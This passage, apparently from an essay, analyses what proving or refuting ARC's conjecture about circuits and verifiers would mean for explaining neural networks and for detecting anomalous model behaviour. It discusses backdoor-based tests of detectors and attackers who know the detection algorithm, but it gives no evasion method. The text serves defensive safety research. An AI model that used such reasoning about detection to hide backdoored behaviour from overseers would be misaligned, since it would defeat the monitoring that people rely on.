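The most useful result would be a proof with a natural verifier, which accepts circuits because of structure that explains property P. Researchers could use its advice strings as a precise language for reasons. They could then test whether those reasons can be separated, and whether removing one changes what the explanation predicts about a particular input. ARC could also try to extend the language to trained networks. Dunbar and Aaronson say that if the conjecture is true and an accurate verifier exists, that would be evidence that rare behaviors create detectable structure and that interpretability is feasible. But the verifier may need advice to detect the structure, so the structure could exist even if nobody could find it in practice.

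The conjecture could also be true for an unsatisfying reason, such as a quirk of the gates that V can exploit. The owner of the vault would learn nothing from this, and researchers would have to restate the conjecture to rule out the quirk.

If the conjecture is false, the implications for detecting anomalous behavior depend largely on which circuits make it false. Dunbar and Aaronson's inference that we should then expect inscrutable circuits inside AI models does not follow from the conjecture's falsity alone. The conjecture is false if every verifier misses some family of circuits. That family can differ between verifiers, and it can contain just one circuit at each of infinitely many sizes.

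If the conjecture is false, no efficient test, even one that uses advice, can accept every circuit with property P without also accepting many random circuits. This would not mean that a large share of circuits have property P without an explanation, or that training would produce such circuits.

Suppose V misses only circuits that nobody could find without an exponentially long search. ARC's version of Gowers's principle would then fail, and ARC's philosophical argument would be wrong. But the effect on detection might be small, because no company could train a model by such a long search. ARC's "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle requires explanations only for models that a given training algorithm produces, so it would need a separate refutation.

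It would be much worse for ARC if ordinary training often produced networks with surprising behavior and no usable explanation. A record of the training would not solve this by itself, because it includes the random starting weights, and a very short training run could end at almost any random network. A verifier that accepted every network with such a record would therefore accept nearly all random networks, so it would have to check how training changed the weights.

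In that case, the vault's owner might have a model that nearly always predicted the cameras correctly, but no explanation of its normal predictions to compare new ones with. The Alignment Research Center says it might lose faith that neural networks are explainable in its sense, and change its research direction, if the conjecture proved false. This result would justify such a change far better than a counterexample that only an impossibly long search could find. It would not rule out detectors based on statistical outliers, like those of Johnston and colleagues, since they need no explanation.

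The conjecture may also never be settled. If it is true but nobody can prove it, researchers will have to rely on other evidence. They could check whether a proposed verifier survives attempts to break it, and whether ARC can explain small trained networks and then larger ones. They can also test detectors directly with backdoors. If a defender using ARC's explanations kept winning against attackers who knew the detection algorithm, that would be good evidence for the detector.
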